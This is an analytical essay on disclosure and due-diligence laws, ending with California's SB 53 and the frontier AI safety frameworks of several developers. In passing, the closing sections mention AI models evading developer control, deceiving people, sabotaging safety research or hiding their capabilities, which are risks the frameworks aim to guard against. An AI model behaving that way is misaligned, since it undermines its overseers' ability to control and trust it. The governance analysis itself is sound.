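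Later research on grading is mixed. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another. But Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading. According to the Transparency Policy Project (2015), these included grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

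Having a standard grade may have mattered more than being legally required to display it. In cities in Los Angeles County that let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards, scores rose by 3.25 points, compared with 4.4 points where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because owners may have been preparing for display to become compulsory soon.

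### Tracing minerals from central Africa

Section 1502 of Dodd-Frank, immediately before the section on mine safety, concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have made money from mining and trading these minerals, which end up in phones, cars and jewellery. The section requires publicly traded companies that use them to investigate whether their purchases could be financing armed groups in Congo or nine neighbouring countries, and to report to the SEC each year. It does not require them to stop buying, as The Journalist's Resource points out. (An appeals court later struck down, on free-speech grounds, a duty to say that products had not been found "conflict free".)

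The country a mineral came from is a fact, but no inspector records it for the company. A phone maker buys a component from a supplier, which buys tantalum from a smelter, which may mix ore from several mines. The phone maker has to send questions down this chain and trust the answers. If its suppliers don't answer, it can report that it does not know the country of origin.

*Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) examined the first conflict minerals reports, which more than 1,300 companies filed in 2014 after having more than three years to prepare. About 80% said they could not determine the minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could certify with confidence that their products were conflict-free.

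Much of the problem was lack of effort. Sarfaty's *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (2015) found that only about 7% of companies reported strong due diligence in those filings. In *Digging for Transparency* (2015), Global Witness and Amnesty International judged that almost 80% of first-year filers had not done even the minimum the law required.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the share of companies able to say whether their minerals came from the region rose from about 30% in 2014 to about half in 2015. The share had barely changed by 2017. Companies seem to have learned what they could from cooperative suppliers and then stalled. Maciá (2023) notes that few researchers have tested whether supply-chain disclosure of any kind, including these reports, puts pressure on companies.

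The law may have harmed people in Congo. A company that wants a clean report can trace its minerals to a responsible Congolese mine or buy from Australia instead. Buying from Australia is often cheaper, and it takes income away from Congolese miners whether or not an armed group controls their mine. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, estimated that the law more than doubled the probability of infant deaths in villages near the affected mines, possibly because mothers could afford less health care.

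Violence may also have increased. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) estimated that in areas with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%. One likely reason is that gold is easy to smuggle, so armed groups that lost revenue from other minerals had more reason to fight over it.

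Supporters of section 1502 reply that armed groups have left many of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. That may be true, but we would also expect it if the groups had moved to gold. It is hard to tell how much of the harm section 1502 caused, because the Congolese government suspended mining in the east for about six months soon after Congress passed the law. Still, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. The evidence that the law reduced harm is therefore weak, and there is a serious possibility that it made some people worse off.

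### Why the results differed

| | Mine safety | Restaurant grades | Conflict minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers learn | Citations, injuries and deaths | An inspection grade | What the company could find out about origin |
| Who records it | Federal inspectors and mine operators | County inspectors | The company, relying on its suppliers |
| Can readers compare firms? | Yes | Yes, though inspectors vary | Poorly, since many firms do not know |
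| Who can act on it | Investors | Diners | Investors, customers and campaigners |
| Best-supported result | Fewer citations and injuries | Higher scores, and more revenue for A grades | More firms able to give an answer |

The mine study gives the clearest evidence about which of these features matter. Good facts do little if the people with power over a firm never see them. Before 2010, citations were already measured events that outside inspectors recorded by common rules, but conduct improved once the information reached people who could sell the company's shares. Inspectors in Los Angeles had also scored restaurants for years, but the scores did not affect revenue until the grades appeared in restaurant windows.

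Companies reported on conflict minerals to the same regulator, under the same Act, and investors could read the filings. But learning that most electronics companies cannot trace their tantalum gives an investor no reason to prefer one company to another.

An outside inspector helps because the firm cannot choose what to measure or leave out the worst result. Restaurant inspectors could be lenient, as the cluster of scores at 90 shows, but only within limits, and a restaurant could not award itself an A. No such inspector exists for most forced labour, so the incident reports suggested in Australia's review could mislead readers.

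Comparability also depends on readers wanting roughly the same thing. Nearly all diners want a clean kitchen, but Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford GSB article that a report card for health insurers would be less useful, because some customers want low prices and others want the best care. Insurers might also change their behaviour to earn a better grade even where the criteria suited them badly. Readers of a good measure of forced labour would at least agree that less is better.

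The two more successful rules both operated alongside enforcement that didn't depend on how shareholders or customers reacted. Federal inspectors could fine a dangerous mine, and Los Angeles County closed any restaurant that scored below 60 in two consecutive inspections.

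## France's vigilance law and the US ban on Xinjiang goods: duties to act

Companies that only have to report on forced labour don't face inspections and fines like those that enforced the mine-safety disclosures. France and the United States require more than reporting. Since 2017 French law has required the largest companies to look for abuse in their supply chains and act on what they find, and courts can order them to pay for harm they should have prevented. Since June 2022 the United States has blocked goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that they were made without forced labour. In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, the government puts Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities to work through coercive labour programmes.

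### A plan that a court can reject

The French statute, *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017), covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must draw up a "vigilance plan", publish it and carry it out effectively. The plan must contain reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. It must cover the subsidiaries the company controls and the suppliers with which it has an established business relationship. A regular shirt supplier is clearly covered, but the farm that grew the cotton may not be.

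A plan has five parts. The company maps and ranks its risks, regularly checks its subsidiaries and suppliers against that map, takes suitable steps to reduce the risks, works with trade unions to set up a channel for warnings, and monitors whether its measures work. Australian and Canadian firms must write about many similar topics, but the French law also requires action, so a French retailer that ranks cotton as its worst risk and then does nothing about it has broken the law.

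The law relies on private claimants instead of a regulator for enforcement. Anyone with a legal interest, such as a union or a campaign group, can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order it to comply, with a penalty that grows until it does. Victims can also sue for damages, but they must show that the company breached its duty, that they suffered harm, and that complying with the law would have prevented the harm.

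Parliament also wanted fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect. CREDA (2017), a business-law research centre, explains that the Council found terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" and "human rights" too imprecise to base a punishment on. The Council left in place the duty itself and the liability for harm. French judges therefore have to apply the kind of vague law that, in Edelman's account, companies usually end up defining for themselves.

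### La Poste and the general risk map

A court first decided a case under the vigilance law on its merits in December 2023, more than six years after the law passed. The Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to improve its vigilance plan. A union had sued La Poste in a dispute that began with the working conditions of undocumented workers in some of its subsidiaries, according to Baker McKenzie's *First conviction of a company*.

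The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12 de la cour d'appel* (2025), upheld that order, which covered four of the plan's five parts. The appeal judges found the risk map too general to show which dangers were most serious and most likely. They also held that a company must exchange information and proposals with unions before designing a warning system, so showing them a finished one does not satisfy the law. The French law improves on the reporting laws by letting a union get a judge to reject a boilerplate plan, whereas a reader of a British statement can only complain.

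The order still dealt mostly with a document, the company's plan. The only part it left unchanged was the one on action to reduce risks, and the court imposed no financial penalty, according to Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance”*. The dispute was over the 2021 plan, so the appeal ruling came about four years later. La Poste (2025) said that it had already carried out some of the order and that the appeal court had substantially corrected the first court's reading of the duty. None of this shows whether the undocumented workers were better off.

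### Yves Rocher and the price of a breach

A French court awarded the first damages under the vigilance law on 12 March 2026, in a suit brought by dismissed workers. In 2018 the Turkish subsidiary of the French cosmetics group Yves Rocher dismissed 132 employees who had joined a union, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The parent company argued that the former employees had sued too late under Turkish law. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris applied French law instead, reasoning in *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026) that Parliament had meant the duty to cover harm abroad.

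The company's risk maps for 2017 and 2018 covered its suppliers but none of its subsidiaries. The judges had to decide whether this gap had caused the dismissals. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Décision du 12 mars 2026* (2026) sets out the evidence that the company knew of the risk. Consultants had warned it in 2012, before it bought the Turkish business, that employers there tended to avoid unions. In April 2018 its managers were exchanging emails about the new union and a feared 40% rise in labour costs. The company also said it had reacted immediately with an action plan in June 2018, which the judges took as an admission that it could have intervened. They concluded that it would have avoided the harm if it had taken the risk seriously.

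That reasoning is convincing for a subsidiary, because the parent could have replaced the local managers. It would be harder to apply to an independent cotton mill with dozens of customers. Even with a subsidiary, a company that feared having to raise pay might have listed union rights on its risk map and still let the dismissals go ahead.

The compensation was small, about €88,000 in total. The court excluded 72 claimants who had already accepted settlements and awarded €8,000 each to six others who had asked for €70,000. The union received €40,000, and two campaign groups each received the €1 they had requested.

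A rough calculation shows how little the damages would deter a company. The 132 dismissed employees were about 30% of the workforce, so the company employed around 440 people. One cleaner in the case earned 2,020 Turkish lira, apparently per month. If everyone had earned that, a 40% rise in labour costs would have come to about 4.3 million lira a year, or roughly €750,000 at 2018 exchange rates. The company's total loss was larger than the damages, because it also paid for the earlier settlements and its lawyers and suffered bad publicity. But a manager who looked only at the damages would find it cheaper to keep the union out.

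The award still mattered to its recipients, one of whom testified that she had sued in Turkey, lost and had to pay the other side's costs. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (2026) praises the court for examining whether the company's precautions were adequate rather than whether they existed, but says it should have gone further.

### How far judges can go

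In a climate change case on 25 June 2026, a Paris court gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to add the emissions from customers' use of its fuel to its vigilance plan, along with measures to address them. The judges refused to choose those measures. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026) explains that a court can check whether measures are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks, and whether the company carries them out, but it cannot dictate detailed measures or impose a target.

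The claimants sued in 2020, and the next hearing is in January 2027. TotalEnergies (2026) has decided to appeal, arguing that the law covers neither climate change nor how customers use a product. If the limit on judges' powers also applies in forced-labour cases, a court could reject a retailer's plan because it ignored cotton farms, but could not order the retailer to stop buying from a particular region. The retailer would have to make a reasonable effort to prevent abuse, but Clifford Chance notes that it would not be automatically liable if abuse occurred.

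The rulings show what a plan must contain and the possible consequences of a breach, but not how most companies covered by the law treat their suppliers. Researchers could use the law's employee thresholds to run a test like the Californian one, comparing the suppliers of French companies just above 5,000 employees with those of companies just below.

### The European version

The European Union adopted a directive modeled on the French law in June 2024. It required large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment, and it included a common rule on liability to victims. After companies and several governments objected to the cost, the Union postponed the directive in 2025 and finished narrowing it in February 2026. The duty now covers companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. The Union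 also removed the common liability rule, so a victim's right to damages will depend on national law.

Companies do not have to comply until July 2029. The EU's separate ban on products made with forced labour takes effect in December 2027. For now, French companies are subject to France's 2017 law.

### What an importer must prove

Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021. The act presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by any company on a government list, are the product of forced labour (law firm Troutman, 2025). The goods cannot enter the country unless the importer provides "clear and convincing" evidence to the contrary, a higher standard than American courts use in most civil cases. Officials don't need to find a victim or prove that a particular factory coerced anyone.

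If customs officers suspect that shirts contain Xinjiang cotton, the importer has two ways to get them released, according to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026). The importer can show that the law does not apply, for example because the cotton came from Texas and nobody on the list handled it. Or it can accept that the cotton came from Xinjiang and try to prove that no forced labour was involved. In either case it has 30 days to respond to the detention notice. If officials have already established the link to Xinjiang, they refuse the goods, and the importer has 180 days to export them, destroy them or protest.

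The proof consists of purchase orders, invoices, production records and transport documents from every stage of the supply chain, translated into English. McAllister and colleagues warn that sworn statements and incomplete records from distant suppliers are unlikely to satisfy officials. A gap in one supplier's records can defeat an importer's whole attempt to overcome the presumption. A sentence about choosing "reputable" suppliers covers a required topic in a Canadian report, but it wouldn't help an importer prove its case here.

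The US government's list had 190 companies by late October 2026, after a record 43 additions in July, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). The three newest are genetics firms, which the government mainly accused of helping to build a mass surveillance system in Xinjiang. That may be a good reason to bar them, but it makes the list's growth a poor measure of action against forced labour.

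The US ban directly affects whether tracing a supply chain is worth the cost. Suppose losing a shipment of shirts would cost an importer $200,000 in sales, storage and return freight. If the importer has no records and customs stops one such shipment in ten, its expected loss is $20,000 per shipment, so it is worth spending $10,000 to trace the cotton. If customs stops only one in a hundred, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and tracing is no longer worthwhile. The incentive therefore depends on how often officials apply the law's presumption, even though the presumption itself stays the same.

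### What customs has stopped

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began counting every import transaction separately in 2026, according to CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*, so older and newer shipment totals are not comparable. The older totals below come from a government fact sheet, *In Just Two Years, Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2024), and from Miller (2026), in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*. The newer totals come from McAllister and colleagues.

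| Period | Shipments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to July 2024 | More than 9,000 reviewed | More than $3.4 billion |
| June 2022 to January 2026 | More than 18,000 reviewed | $3.81 billion |
| October 2024 to April 2026, new method | 17,651 detained, 10,959 of them refused entry | $294.76 million |

Importers rarely get detained shipments released. Under the new counting method, customs had refused 62% of detained shipments by April 2026, and some of the rest were still awaiting a decision. Troutman (2026) reports that, by the older count, customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year and released about 6.5% of them. The statistics combine importers who proved that their goods had nothing to do with Xinjiang with those who overcame the presumption, so even the few releases are little evidence of working conditions there.

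In the older totals, the number of shipments roughly doubled between July 2024 and January 2026, but their total value rose by only about $400 million. The average value per shipment fell from around $380,000 in the first two years to less than $50,000 afterwards. Reuters reports that solar panels account for the vast majority of the value customs has stopped. One likely explanation is therefore that the big panel importers changed suppliers, which would mean the ban affected what companies buy.

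Weaker enforcement could also explain some of the fall. CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* found that customs stopped 14 shipments in July 2025, compared with an average of about 600 a month for that fiscal year. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes detentions as comparatively low over the following year, with signs of an increase in June 2026. The totals alone don't show whether importers have cleaned up their supply chains or officials are checking less.

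The costs are easier to see. Reuters reports that American companies have furloughed workers and delayed solar projects because of stalled shipments. An importer whose supply chain is free of forced labor still has to pay for the records that show this, and may lose a sale while officials review them.

### Diversion and the workers

When an American retailer stops buying Xinjiang cotton, Chinese mills do not necessarily use less of it. A mill can fill American orders with other cotton and sell cloth made from Xinjiang cotton to countries without a ban. This is legal under the American rules, and it does not improve conditions for the pickers. A supplier can also send the Xinjiang cloth to a factory in a third country, which sews it into shirts and exports them to the United States. This is illegal, because the ban covers goods made even partly in Xinjiang, but the ban can stop the shirts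 only if someone detects where the cotton came from.

US customs guidance from 2026 includes isotopic testing, a tool that readers of modern-slavery statements lack. The test compares the chemical signature of a material such as cotton with that of the place where it supposedly grew, so a laboratory can check a supplier's claim without trusting the supplier. But neither the test nor American customs records will detect cloth that a mill sold outside the United States. To measure this diversion, researchers have to follow Xinjiang's exports to every market, including the cloth and yarn that factories in other countries turn into other goods.

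The effect on workers in Xinjiang is even harder to establish. Lower demand may make coerced labour less profitable, but the state runs the labour programmes and may continue them for political reasons. A private factory owner there cannot easily opt out of the programmes or invite independent inspectors to prove that the staff are free. The presumption also affects employers who coerce nobody, and their workers could lose income as Congolese miners did when buyers left. But a law that required proof of coercion at each factory would stop very little, because the people with the evidence cannot give it.

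The US ban gives importers a stronger reason to investigate than any reporting law does, at least while officials enforce it. The French law lets claimants challenge empty plans and sometimes win compensation, but the process is slow and costs the company little. Neither the French judgments nor the American customs totals measure how suppliers treat their workers, so the case for duties to act rests more on the incentives they create than on proven improvements.

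An older American import rule is more encouraging. US customs can order a particular producer's goods blocked on reasonable suspicion of forced labour, and it issued four such orders in the first half of 2026. McAllister and colleagues report that it also modified an existing order on palm oil after concluding that the problems had been fixed. This is only one case, and it would help to have the workers' own account. But a palm oil producer can regain access to the US market by fixing its problems, which is much harder for a factory in Xinjiang.

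## California's SB 53 and the frameworks published under it

California's legislature tried to impose a duty to act on AI developers before it settled for disclosure. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which instead requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

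### From a duty to a disclosure law

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Bommasani, Singer and their colleagues published the group's final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, expanded SB 53 over the following months. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, he said the updated bill moved away from liability and towards transparency. The expansion still lost the bill some support. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the state senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May and the final version 29 to 8 in September.

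The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report. However, the law leaves out most of the outside checking the report recommended. The AI company Anthropic endorsed the bill with the experts' motto, "trust but verify", but the law does not require verification by anyone outside the company. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report the extent of their involvement for each new model. It might comply with the second requirement by reporting that no third parties were involved.

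SB 53 was the version that could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. The legislature seems to have known the limits of its choice. It wrote in its findings that it intends to create transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which SB 53 does not require.

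### What a developer must publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach that total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

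The law covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gave a thousand people dangerous medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

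A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics. Some are about organisation, such as following industry standards, protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to incidents and making sure that staff carry out the framework. Others concern the decisions that determine how safe a model is, and there the law names the subject and lets the developer supply the answer:

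| What the developer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|
| Describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie |
| Describe how it applies safeguards after testing | Which safeguards to apply, and how strong they must be |
| Describe how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively | How much risk to accept |
| Describe its use of outside assessors | How often to use them, and whom to choose |
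| Explain when a modified model needs a new report | How much change is enough |
| Review the framework every year | Whether to strengthen or weaken it |

Under SB 53, one developer could set its biological threshold at any measurable help to a novice, another could set it at a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, and both would comply. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent".

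The transparency reports come closer to fact disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of the content is basic information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A test result is more informative than a policy, but the developer chooses the test, runs it and writes the summary. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

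The public sees even less about models that a company uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and campaign groups can't act on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office.

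### What holds a developer to its framework

SB 53 goes further than a disclosure-only law because it requires large developers to follow standards of conduct that they write themselves. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and breaking its own rules is a violation. By contrast, a British retailer can publish a policy on forced labour and ignore it without breaching section 54.

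Under SB 53, California can seek a fine if a developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and then skips a model. Skipping the test would not break a promise only to consult outside experts "where appropriate". A developer can also change its promise, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. On a literal reading, it could drop the laboratory test, release the model the next day and publish its justification a few weeks later.

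SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company whose competent tests missed a danger, but not one that hid a test its model failed. The exemption applies only to statements, so a developer that breaks its framework in good faith has still violated the law. Vague claims are hard to prove false, though, as the lawsuits over cat food and chocolate showed.

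Under the whistleblower rules, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

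SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who learns that the company skipped a test must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

### How good the frameworks were before the law

Just before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on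 each criterion, and commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But none reached 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. The median for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

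The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and young industries rarely manage risk as well as aviation does. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. This is a fairer standard for judging what the companies left undone, because a competitor had already put each of those commitments in writing. However, smaller companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make.

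Like the studies of modern-slavery statements, this one measures the information disclosed. A framework gets credit for promising an audit, regardless of how good the auditor is.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026) with company grades from before and after the law took effect. For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence available by 3 June.

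| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Two companies' framework grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. On the American scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a B is worth 3, the five companies' average rose only from 1.90 to 1.94, a change that small differences in the reviewers' opinions could explain. The institute found the 2026 frameworks fuller than before but said they had "weak teeth". Its reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

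### More reporting, weaker promises

Anthropic's revisions show how a framework can become more informative while requiring less. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It also moved some expensive future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped developing models, less careful competitors would take the lead.

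In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some used only internally, with its reasons for going ahead. It also began to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old pledge also had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

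Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This is a serious problem for any strict framework, because a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold that triggers an expensive safeguard. An outside tester could reduce that pressure while the company kept the safeguard.

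Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records that version 3.1, in early April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company publishes marked-up comparisons for most versions, which is more than most developers do, but anyone checking its conduct has to know which version applied at the time.

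Google DeepMind changed its framework in the opposite order, loosening it before the law and tightening parts of it afterwards. Version 2.0, from February 2025, set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0, published a week before Newsom signed SB 53, referred only to acceleration beyond "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and let the company consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Stelling and colleagues marked the new definitions down as less precise, and the removal of the numerical example supports their view.

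Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added earlier warning levels for some dangers and stronger security against insiders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls it a meaningful improvement but finds the new governance section thin. It is still unclear who may block a release. For biological and similar weapons, a new level applies to "significant" harm and an existing one to "severe" harm, but the framework does not explain the difference.

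OpenAI relaxed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version the company would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. A February 2025 draft from xAI committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but by August the wording had changed to "may notify".

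Several of these changes came while California was making the frameworks enforceable. Companies may have loosened their promises because they expected the state to enforce them. Competition is at least as plausible an explanation, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions could reflect what a company had learned. Whatever the cause, publication did not lead companies to outdo one another on the promises that would be most burdensome to keep.

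### The voluntary document and the legal one

California may not be able to enforce the frameworks that researchers usually score. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

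OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two companies with the highest scores in the SaferAI study now each have a second document for legal purposes. Google DeepMind does not appear to have made this split.

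One argument for keeping SB 53 frameworks separate from voluntary policies is that lawyers would probably remove ambitious goals if the state could fine a company for missing any goal it published. But the law may cover the voluntary policies too, whatever companies call them. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. That definition largely fits the voluntary policies, and the attorney general could argue that they count. The ban on false statements covers them in any case, but a pledge made sincerely and later abandoned was not false when the company made it.

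### One section, sentence by sentence

OpenAI's legal framework has a six-sentence section on safety mitigations, where the company should explain what it will do about a dangerous model. The table sorts these sentences by who could check them.

| What OpenAI wrote, in brief | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| It implements "appropriate safety mitigations" | Nobody, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate |
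| It tailors them to reduce risks "to acceptable levels" | Nobody, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| It does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds sufficient safeguards | An insider who knew how OpenAI had judged the risk |
| It uses monitoring, experts and other techniques to see whether more safeguards are needed | An insider, who could see whether the monitoring exists |
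| It may approve and deploy a model whose remaining risk is acceptable | Nobody, because this is a permission and not a promise |
| It documents why it considers the risks acceptable | An insider or an official who could demand the document |

An ordinary reader cannot check any of the six. Elsewhere the framework describes some dangerous capabilities concretely. For example, a model is in the highest cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. But the framework does not specify which safeguards a model in that tier must have. Its section on outside experts begins "We may solicit", so OpenAI could consult nobody and still comply.

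OpenAI's firmest promises are in the section on updates. The company commits to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days and to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months. Anyone can check the first promise on the website, and an insider can check the second. Both largely repeat what SB 53 requires. The whistleblower rules may do more than publication to enforce this framework, because only insiders can check the promises about safeguards, and the rules cover the employees most likely to know whether OpenAI keeps them.

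### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The law's first public test involved an older and more specific OpenAI document, the Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but said it was taking precautions.

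Within five days, the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out the argument. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release, which would be a violation if the framework was legally binding.

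OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the views of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

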